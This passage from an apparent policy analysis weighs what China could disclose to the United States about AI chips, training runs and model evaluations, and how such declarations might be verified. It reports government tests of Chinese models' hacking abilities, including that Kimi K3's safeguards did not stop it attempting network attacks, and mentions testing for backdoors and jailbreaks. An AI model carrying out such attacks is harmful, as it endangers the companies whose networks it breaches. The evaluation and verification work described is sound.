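The later cases give the parity view only partial support. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States, yet its negotiators still did not supply figures for their own forces. The Americans reported that General Nikolai Ogarkov asked them not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians, who were not supposed to know about them. That looks more like the institutional habit Wu Riqiang found in China than fear of attack. Moscow provided its numbers in 1979, long after American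 satellites had counted the launchers, and gave no total for warheads. It accepted inspections in 1987, after its leaders and policy had changed, though the balance of strategic forces was much as it had been in 1979. Khrushchev had also offered three inspections when the Soviet Union was far behind, so parity was not strictly necessary.

Parity probably made openness easier for Moscow, but it released its numbers late, and they mostly confirmed what Washington already knew. The Soviet record suggests that Beijing would first declare what outsiders can already measure, such as the size of the Horinger data centre or the abilities of a model that anyone can download. Smuggled chips are the opposite case, because the highest outside estimate is more than five times the lowest and secrecy still keeps information from outsiders. How close China is to parity also differs between the three kinds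 of disclosure. Chinese commentators are fairly relaxed about the gap in models, and the news site Guancha acknowledged in an interview with Cai that Chinese models still trail the best American ones. The gap in compute is so much larger that waiting for parity would postpone a chip declaration for many years.

### Washington's reluctance

The argument about what would persuade China assumes that the United States wants to trade, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Daley thinks two governments would want to warn each other of large training runs only if both expect AI development to continue, neither believes that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly, and each fears the consequences of an emergency response to a surprise more than it values concealment. If a large lead could become permanent, the leader would have no incentive to exchange warnings.

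Daley's point is a serious problem for McGuire's argument. McGuire expects a lead of 18 to 24 months to make China accept mutual limits, but that lead would also give Washington less reason to accept any. President Trump already reasons this way, saying after the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The American lead at which both governments would want an agreement may therefore be closer to today's than to the one McGuire recommends, or even smaller than today's.

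Some American critics oppose even balanced commitments. *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the May summit by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favoured talks but urged American negotiators to avoid formal frameworks, binding commitments and even "verifiable metrics", which would rule out a two-way declaration of chips or training runs. It cited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Japan announced its withdrawal from the naval treaty in 1934 and built freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

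These examples are better arguments against limits than against disclosure. A country that reports how many chips its companies own can still buy more. The Soviet case could even support verification, because the convention had no inspectors and the other members had no reliable way to discover the cheating. R Street's more relevant objection is that AI has no measure comparable to a battleship's tonnage, since a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. Chips and computation are easier to count, though they too measure ability only roughly. If Washington followed R Street's advice, it would not propose a mutual exchange of figures, so China would not have to refuse one.

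### The November 2026 chip rule

The rule on rented chips changed what each side had to trade. The Commerce Department released it three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Its threshold of about 750 H100s equals only about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies to groups of linked data centres as well as single sites. Chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if their operator starts renting them to Chinese companies on that scale.

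One effect is that Washington can learn about rented Chinese compute without asking Beijing. Suppliers must find out whether Chinese firms own or control a data centre's customers, and keep records of the checks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the operator withholds the information, the government will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The checks also cover intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia would make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. American officials will not get a complete list, because companies hold the records and the rule does not cover smaller rentals. Even so, Beijing can now demand less in return for information about rented chips.

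The rule also gave Chinese officials a new reason for secrecy. If China had declared its rented chips in October, the Commerce Department would have known in November which data centres to write to. A Chinese official arguing for a declaration would now have to explain why Washington would not use a future list that way.

On the other hand, the rule gave Washington something new to offer. Officials will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so they could approve some in exchange for information without repealing the rule. Operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain licences, which gives the two governments until mid-February 2027 to reach a deal before those customers start to lose access. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, according to the Bureau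 of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Bessent is also the leading American voice on the AI dialogue.

American politics would make such a deal difficult. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the scandal that had just led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. The House of Representatives passed its own bill on remote access in January, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs its committee on China, praised the rule for closing loopholes. Members of Congress who wanted the controls would probably attack any president who traded licences for a Chinese declaration that nobody could check.

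Beijing at first responded angrily. The Commerce Ministry complained that the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called it "economic coercion", as Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reported. Two days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Xi had an incentive to protect his relationship with Trump because China badly needed to stop further controls. That incentive kept Beijing in the talks after the rule came out, and staying did not require it to disclose any information.

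## What each disclosure would reveal

The more a disclosure would harm China, the more Beijing would want in return. A disclosure would do little harm if Washington already knew the information or could not act on it. American officials do not know China's chip holdings with any precision and would act on that information at once. They have already tested many of China's best models themselves, so disclosing those models' capabilities would reveal less.

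### Chip holdings

Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China's legal purchases and domestic production of AI chips came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch's middle estimate for smuggling raises the total to nearly 1.9 million. Earlier smuggling estimates from the Washington think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk were lower. CNAS (2025) counted chips of all kinds and covered only 2024. ChinaTalk converted that count to H100-equivalents and projected it through 2025.

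| Estimate | Middle | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China in 2024 (CNAS) | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Compute smuggled through 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Compute smuggled through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| China's whole stock at the end of 2025 (worked out from Epoch AI's figures) | 1.9 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 to 2.8 million |
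| Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 6 percent of Nvidia's output at most |

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as missing from legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, then raised it on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The estimates are fairly close, but they use some of the same evidence, and both include a guess at what reporters and prosecutors missed.

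Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the missing chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. If the other 50,000 were found in a warehouse outside China, Epoch AI's list would shrink by more than a third. A truthful Chinese declaration would show whether the missing chips are in China.

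Outsiders have also found traces of smuggling in official records. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that traces illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Such work proves that smuggling happens and identifies some routes, but it can't establish the total amount smuggled.

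Another way to estimate China's chip stock is to divide the computing power its AI services need by the share of chips in use at any moment. ChinaTalk estimates that share at 20 percent, with a possible range of 10 to 30. Each percentage point changes the result by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, so a three-point error would shift it by more than half a million.

A declaration would add most on the following points.

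**Domestic output.** Huawei described its chip plans to 2030 at an engineering conference in 2026, but outsiders must estimate how many chips it makes. Epoch AI does this by tracing the memory they use. Of the 1.5 million chips it expects Huawei to make in 2026, about 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can produce in quantity. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. A third of the output depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

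An exact count of each type of chip would show the US Commerce Department how well its memory controls were working and when the stockpile would run out. The total would matter less. McGuire generously assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, half a million more than Epoch AI expects, and still estimated their computing power at only 4 percent of Nvidia's. Chinese sources prefer figures that show progress. The Fudan University analysts report that Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, but that share doesn't reflect how much weaker each Chinese chip is.

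A declared compute total would help American officials estimate how many smuggled chips China holds. They could subtract domestic output and licensed imports, which Washington already knows about because it issues the licences, and treat most of the remainder as contraband. In 2026 Washington reportedly allowed each of about ten Chinese buyers up to 75,000 H200s, which would add 750,000 H100-equivalents if every buyer took its full share. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so the owners need not fear Chinese police, but their suppliers in Singapore, Malaysia or the United States could go to prison.

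**Rented capacity abroad.** *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers can rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. The number that Chinese companies rent is unknown. A declaration would identify the data centres that serve them, which Washington could then act against under the November 2026 rule. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed new models because it lost access to advanced chips. If that is true, the rule hurt a leading Chinese company within weeks.

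**Locations.** A rival could use a list of sites to plan an attack, but it could find most of them by satellite anyway. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at some three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. Outsiders know least about the sites that serve the army and the intelligence agencies. Beijing could leave those off the list, but if it also gave a true national total, anyone could subtract the chips at the listed sites and see roughly how many it had left out.

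### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that China declares a cluster of 100,000 identical chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips never work at full speed during training, so suppose that they average 35 percent and run for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

That would be about half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and 80 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3. If licensed imports and domestic production explain only 70,000 of the chips, the other 30,000 would point to evasion, unless American analysts have underestimated what Chinese factories can make.

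If China declared only the size of the training run, the evidence of evasion would be much weaker. 70,000 chips could do the same work in 90 days at 50 percent of full speed, or in 129 days at 35 percent. American officials would have to know both the speed and the duration before they could accuse anyone of smuggling. A government that wanted to share the size of its training runs but hide its chips could leave out the dates.

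### Why a chip list costs more than it seems

A warhead count would help an enemy plan an attack, but it would not help anyone stop China from building more warheads, because China makes its own. A chip declaration would help the United States enforce its sanctions in peacetime. If it showed which distributor had supplied a Chinese data centre, the Commerce Department could cut off that distributor the same month.

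Almost any total would also give Washington a reason to keep its controls. A small number would suggest the controls were working, while a large one would suggest they leaked, which McGuire would take as a reason to tighten them. Sebastian Mallaby might take a large number as a reason to drop the controls, but Chinese officials could hardly count on that after the November rule.

A chip declaration would also reveal more than a warhead count. The Pentagon and SIPRI nearly agree on the size of China's arsenal. Analysts share sources, so the true number could be further off than that agreement suggests, but nobody now publishes a range as wide as the one for smuggled chips. Beijing is refusing to confirm a warhead count that its rivals think they roughly know, whereas declaring its smuggled chips would give them a number they don't have.

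Publishing a chip list would in some respects harm China less than publishing a warhead count. The list would become useless within a few years as better chips arrived, and a list of civilian chips could not help an enemy destroy China's means of retaliation. A Chinese general would probably rather publish the chip list, but the officials responsible for technology would probably rather publish the warhead count.

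### Training runs

Outsiders can already estimate the size of most leading Chinese training runs, and declaring it would reveal little else. Under the invented example's assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly what DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main run required, would need fewer than 4,000 chips for 90 days. That is a tiny part of China's stock, so declaring the run's size would reveal nothing about smuggling. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export rule, would need about 37,000 chips. Declaring size will therefore reveal more as Chinese companies train larger models.

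The date of a run is more sensitive if China has to give it in advance. Daley observes that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. But Washington could use advance notice to time its interference. If a company announced a three-month run on rented chips in Malaysia, the Commerce Department could press the data centre to cancel the contract halfway through. Giving notice of a run on chips inside China would be much safer.

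A rival could also judge how efficient a developer's methods are by comparing the size of a training run with the model's test results. If two models perform equally well and one took a tenth of the computation, its developer has better methods. American officials would like to know how much Chinese companies achieve with each chip, because they could then judge how far a chip shortage can hold China back. DeepSeek already publishes much of this information, but a declaration covering every large run would include the failed ones, which companies rarely publish.

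Hardware is harder for Beijing to discuss. By 2025 only two notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). An honest account of the others would mostly list Nvidia chips. Naming the H800s that DeepSeek has already disclosed would be harmless, but naming the Blackwell chips that Will DePue says several companies have used would not. Tom's Hardware reported, in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, that Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, was in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom. The hardware entry in a training declaration would thus be a small chip list, with the same consequences for the suppliers.

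### The distillation dispute

A full description of a training run would also have to include the sources of the data, which would draw Beijing into an argument about distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers and, where possible, its reasoning steps, and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer gains some of the stronger model's ability without doing all the computation behind it. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but American developers forbid competitors to distil theirs.

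Shortly before the May 2026 summit, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which it attributed mainly to actors in China. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of the same thing on 8 September. McGuire calls the distillation theft. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. The Fudan analysts treat the memorandum as part of the pressure in Washington for tighter controls.

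Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the American companies hold the account records and the Chinese companies hold the training data. Test results offer only indirect evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's model was poor at writing software exploits. This is plausible because the publicly available versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so a company copying their answers would collect few good examples. But a shortage of chips or specialised training could have caused the same weakness.

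A data declaration admitting that Chinese companies had used distillation would support the American case for sanctions. If the declaration denied it, Anthropic's or OpenAI's records might contradict the denial, and Beijing would then have submitted a false declaration. American companies can see suspicious accounts, but they don't know how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. That is probably the most valuable thing they could learn from a declaration, since it would show how much China would lose if they blocked distillation. Tom's Hardware estimated in late November 2026 that tighter defences against distillation could help widen the gap from between three and six months to about nine.

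A warhead count involves no such admission, because it reveals how many weapons a country has but not where the designs came from. The closest nuclear parallel is the Cox Report, after which the laboratory exchanges ended. A dispute over distillation could do similar damage to talks on AI, and demanding training data would be a quick way to start that dispute.

### Evaluation results

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested Chinese models without any declaration from Beijing. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The results included these:

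| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–100% | 96–97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, partly secret (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, secret (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

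The gap is small on public tests and much larger on tests with secret questions. One possible reason is that DeepSeek's model was trained on the public questions or similar ones. Another is that the mathematics tests are too easy to distinguish good models from better ones.

CAISI combined the results by estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the resulting scale and DeepSeek scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek's. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag comes from this scale.

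UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, concentrating on cyberattack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The agencies used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. They also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

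| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once given access to their networks. However, the simulation had no defenders, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do against a company that was monitoring its network. The agencies also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

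Washington therefore knows a good deal about the dangerous abilities of China's public models, and in some areas may know more than Beijing does. Both governments say they care about whether criminals or terrorists could use a model that anyone can obtain, and a Chinese declaration could leave out the army's models without being less useful on that question.

### China's response to foreign tests

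Chinese commentators have mostly disputed the size of the AI gap with the US or the motive for measuring it. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported that the gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The journal Wenhua Zongheng translated *Red Lines*, the CNAS assessment of the dangers of Chinese AI, and told readers to approach it critically. Its editors argued that the supposed threats ultimately served to persuade the American government to suppress China. *Red Lines* reported that DeepSeek's R1 model scored 38.6 percent on a test of virology skills, while humans averaged 22.6 percent. It also urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release.

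American officials have given China some reason for suspicion. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That November, CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking included a "CCP alignment score". An article in Just Security proposed that Washington use tests of jailbreaking, hidden backdoors and ideological bias to define a trustworthy model, and predicted that no Chinese model would come close to passing.

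Beijing could reasonably fear that any test results it disclosed would become advertising for American companies or grounds for a ban. But CAISI can already provide material for both, so the additional harm would be small. Publishing Chinese results might even help Beijing, because CAISI would no longer be the main official source.

An exchange of results would also give Beijing information about American models that it can't get now. American agencies can download China's best open models, but the US government restricts Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model's predecessor. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two governments compare testing methods and ways of reducing risk, without bargaining or discussing export controls.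 It also warns Washington not to use such talks to limit what Chinese models can do.

Declaring a weakness might not change American policy much either. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, yet Americans still describe China as catching up or about to win. She attributes this to anxiety about losing a race, which leads people to trust whatever evidence confirms their fear. If she is right, even a truthful Chinese report of poor scores would not persuade Washington to relax. It also would not reveal a new weakness for Washington to exploit, since the scores are already public.

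### Ranking the three by cost

Chip holdings would cost Beijing the most to disclose, training runs less, and evaluation results the least.

| Disclosure | What Washington already knows | What it could do with the rest | Cost to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip holdings | The total to within a factor of two, smuggling to within a factor of five or six | Cut off suppliers, rented data centres and memory | Highest |
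| Training runs | The size of most leading runs, the hardware behind few | Block suppliers, interrupt runs abroad, defend against distillation | Middle |
| Evaluation results | Scores for any model it can download or rent | Publicise weaknesses and restrict sales | Lowest |
| Warhead count, for comparison | Roughly 600 to 620 | Plan a first strike or a missile defence | High, mainly in case of war |

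As the worked example shows, a rival can't reliably calculate how many chips a country has from its training runs without knowing the runs' dates and the chips' speed. Today's Chinese runs also use too few chips for the calculation to reveal much. The argument for putting training runs first, that a rival can calculate a country's chips from them, will be stronger if Chinese companies begin training models a hundred times larger.

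A test of a model's hacking ability could reveal a weapon, whereas a list of chips reveals only equipment, so there is good reason to expect China to keep the army's test results secret. That reason doesn't apply to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's public models, which are the ones a criminal could use.

The ranking also leaves out how much the harm to China varies within each kind of disclosure. Disclosing a national total of Chinese-made chips would harm Beijing much less than disclosing a list of Nvidia chips with their suppliers. Disclosing the size of a training run would do almost no harm, while disclosing its hardware and data could expose a company to American sanctions. In each case the most damaging information concerns what China still obtains from the United States and its allies, whether chips, memory, rented computing or the answers of American models. The harm should decrease as China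 replaces those supplies, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia before 2030.

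## Whether a declaration can be checked without exposing secrets

A disclosure is riskier when the inspector learns more than whether it is true. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also see who supplied them and who uses them. If the check revealed only whether China's statement was correct, a stronger rival would not learn where China was weak, and the weaker-side argument would be much less persuasive. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, China could allow enough access to expose cheating without giving its rival a reason to break the agreement. Nuclear weapons laboratories have tried to build checks of this kind since the late 1980s, and Chinese scientists have published several of their own.

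### The information barrier

An inspector may have to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead and not a decoy. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its readings would also show how the warhead was built. An information barrier puts a computer between the detector and the inspector, which compares the readings with an agreed standard and displays only yes or no. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, explain that the standard can be a recorded reading from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, or a list of properties, such as containing more than two kilograms of plutonium.

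In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to Russian officials at Los Alamos. It tested six properties of plutonium and showed only whether each matched the declaration. Russian scientists demonstrated their own version in 2009. Neither government has used one to enforce a treaty.

Much of the Chinese work comes from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons and where Yan also worked. Liu Suping and colleagues (2001) connected a gamma-ray detector to two computers, one for the hosts and one for the inspector. The hosts' software either blanked out the sensitive parts of the readings or replaced them with one of three answers: uranium weapon, plutonium weapon or not nuclear. The system correctly identified three mock warheads. The team admitted that an inspector shown partly blanked readings would wonder whether the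 hosts had also altered the visible part. It also wrote that no inspected country would accept a method that was too intrusive, however well it worked. According to Yan and Glaser, the same institute finished a system in 2011 that resembled the Los Alamos one. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined physical encryption with a simple classification algorithm in *Study on Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technology*.

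With any electronic barrier, the inspector has to worry that the hosts have hidden a trapdoor that makes the machine pass a fake, and the hosts have to worry that the inspector's side has hidden a channel that leaks the readings. *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, from Princeton, proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The hosts preload the detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. A genuine warhead then fills in the negative exactly, so the inspector sees a blank.

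Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), of the China Institute of Atomic Energy, made the same complaint in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* about information barriers from British, American and Russian laboratories, which they said required both sides to believe there were no hidden backdoors. They explain their alternative with a ring-shaped tunnel that has a locked door at the far end. One person enters by either branch, out of sight, and a second person then calls out which branch to return by. Someone who doesn't know the door's password can obey only if they happened to enter by that branch, which is a one-in-two chance. The chance of succeeding 16 times in a row without the password is one in 65,536, and the second person never hears the password.

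In the warhead version, a neutron source sets off fission in the object under inspection. The emitted neutrons pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes. The hosts have plugged 60 percent of the holes in a secret pattern, which scrambles the image. Bubble detectors, which have no electronics to bug, record what gets through, and a neural network determines whether the object contains enough weapons-grade uranium. The two countries would train the network together on simulated warheads and seal it before use.

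The team has tested the system only in simulation. They designed it to accept loose uranium of the right mass and enrichment, so a country could present a lump of uranium as a warhead and keep the real one. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a South China Morning Post report, reported that the researchers still had to convince Chinese military leaders that the system would not leak secrets.

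The barriers in this research hide how a warhead is built, but an inspector who gets a yes for each container in a store also learns how many containers there are, and Chinese officials object to disclosing that number. China has therefore worked on barriers for more than twenty years while saying nothing about the size of its arsenal. Whether a similar barrier would help with AI also depends on whether the secret is the declared fact itself or something an inspector would see while checking it.

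### Declared chip inventories

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring AI hardware as ready now, reachable with engineering alone, in need of research, or speculative. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, found that the methods a treaty would need most were the least mature. The four main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What the other side learns | Who receives it | Readiness in 2026 |
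|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chip inventory | Number, type and site of chips, perhaps serial numbers | The other government or a joint body | Inspectors could count chips now; a registry needs only engineering |
| Tamper-evident log | Coded fingerprints of data traffic, then a pass or fail on samples | The other side's inspectors | A design that nobody has built |
| Proof that a run stayed under a limit | Whether the total was below the limit | Inspectors using a jointly trusted cluster | Needs several years of research |
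| Agreed tests | Scores, or only that the tests took place | The other government, or nobody | Tests exist; linking a result to the model in use is unsolved |

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and track it from the factory to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari thinks this is practical partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make the relevant chips in 2023. A government could also check roughly where a chip is by having a server send it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, which rules out Inner Mongolia. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

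Filtering a chip list could hide only some of what it gives away. If China declared serial numbers, Nvidia could presumably look up who first bought each chip, and American prosecutors could trace the smuggling route. China could instead declare only totals for each site and let inspectors count chips at a few sites chosen at random, with the labels covered as the warheads were under New START. But Washington would still learn the total, and could subtract domestic output and licensed imports to estimate how many chips were smuggled.

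Western researchers' proposals mostly leave this problem aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines only the technical feasibility of chip tracking and on-site inspection, and excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a scheme to locate all but trivially small chip clusters, which would have to include the Chinese army's. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, with continuous inspection at declared sites, tamper-proof cameras and limits on how fast chips may exchange data. China accepted inspectors at chemical plants, but this would be closer to a permanent inspection presence.

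### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is easier to filter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would sit where a data centre's cables meet the outside world and compute a hash of all the data that passed through. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data and that nobody can turn back into the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the data centre would keep the data.

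The inspectors would later pick hashes at random and request the data they were computed from. The operator would take that data to a separate, monitored facility, which would rerun the computation and check the result without showing the inspectors the contents. With 3,200 requests, the inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

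Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. Glass splitters would divide the light in the cable so that both sides could watch the same signal without interfering with it. The device needs random numbers to remove hidden messages, and both sides would contribute to each number so that neither could determine it alone. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

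However, nobody has built it, and it would work only if inspectors could be sure that the building had no other connection to the outside. A dishonest operator could still hide information in the ordinary answers its models send to customers, because repeated computations do not always give the same result. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining leak. They note that DeepSeek has published software that makes its own model's computations repeat exactly, which would help close it. A Chinese company has already contributed, for its own reasons, to a tool that inspectors might use.

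### Proving that a run stayed under a limit

Suppose the two governments agreed to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations. China might want to prove that a run had stayed below the limit without describing it. Under the method Ansari reviews, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. Inspectors choose a few intervals and repeat the training from one saved copy to the next. If they get the same model, the record is probably accurate, and they can add up the intervals to get the size of the run. Purely mathematical proofs would let the developer keep every copy to itself, but they are still far too slow for a large run. The inspectors would therefore have to repeat the work on a cluster that both governments trusted, where pieces of the model and its data would be at some risk of exposure.

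The alternative is for each chip to count its own operations and sign the total. Nvidia's H100 has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to reach data centres. If work had started at the end of 2026, such counting would become useful between 2032 and 2034. By then many of China's chips may be Huawei's, and Nvidia's design would not cover them.

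Even a perfect proof would show only that the declared run was small. A developer could split a large run into several small ones, or train somewhere it had not declared. American officials would therefore want to know how many other chips China had, so even the least revealing check would depend on China declaring its chip stock, which would reveal the most. This is a serious problem for a cap, but a smaller one if the two sides want only advance notice of large runs, because a partial warning is still useful.

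### Agreed tests

If both countries ran the same tests for dangerous abilities but kept the scores secret, neither could know whether the other had run them properly. Secure areas inside chips could in principle certify that a particular test had run and given a particular result, without revealing the model. At the time of the research Ansari reviews, this worked only on a single chip, while large models need many.

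Exchanged scores may also not describe the model that people are using. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not tell whether the model a company had tested was the one it was serving. Open weights partly solve this, because a foreign laboratory can test the same file that everyone else downloads. But DeepSeek's own service could still run a different version, and outsiders cannot check closed models this way.

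What any test can prove is also disputed. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that observing a model's behaviour is not enough. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare behavioural testing with nuclear inspections, which rest on physical measurements that independent experts can validate. Inspectors once told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement shows that a model will never help someone build a weapon. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but it matters less in an exchange meant only to compare models' known capabilities.

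### Better monitoring also means better guesses

Daley doubts that better monitoring tools alone will make agreement easier, and the invented figures used earlier for Coe and Vaynman's theory illustrate why. In that example, the weaker side could safely allow only a 50 percent chance of detection, because at that level its rival's possible gain reached 10, the value of the agreement. Suppose better software raises the chance of detection from the same records to the 75 percent that the agreement needs, but also extracts 1.5 times as much information about the weaker side's vulnerabilities. The rival's possible gain then rises to 15, and the agreement is unsafe. The weaker side can bring the gain back to 10 by handing over a third less data, but detection then falls back to 50 percent. Only a filter that raised detection while holding the gain at 10 would help.

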